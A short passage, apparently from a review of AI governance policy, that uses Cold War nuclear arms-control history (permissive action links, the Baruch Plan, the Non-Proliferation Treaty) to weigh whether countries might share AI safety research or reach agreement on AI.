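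The most practical policy may be the one in the row on safety. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about *permissive action links*, devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that countries have a similar reason to share ways of keeping AI under control. One country could begin alone by publishing its safety research. But a study by Jeffrey Ding, which Hatz reviews, found that sharing more complex nuclear safety technology required close cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing AI safety methods may be difficult for the same reason.

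The history of nuclear treaties also suggests that agreement may depend on both sides feeling vulnerable. A RAND study by Benjamin Boudreaux and others, also in Hatz's review, contrasts the Baruch Plan with the later Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Soviet Union rejected the plan while the United States alone had the bomb. The treaty became possible after both superpowers could destroy each other and saw a common interest in keeping the weapons from other countries. Boudreaux and his co-authors doubt that governments will reach a similar agreement on AI until they share an idea of what a stable balance would look like.
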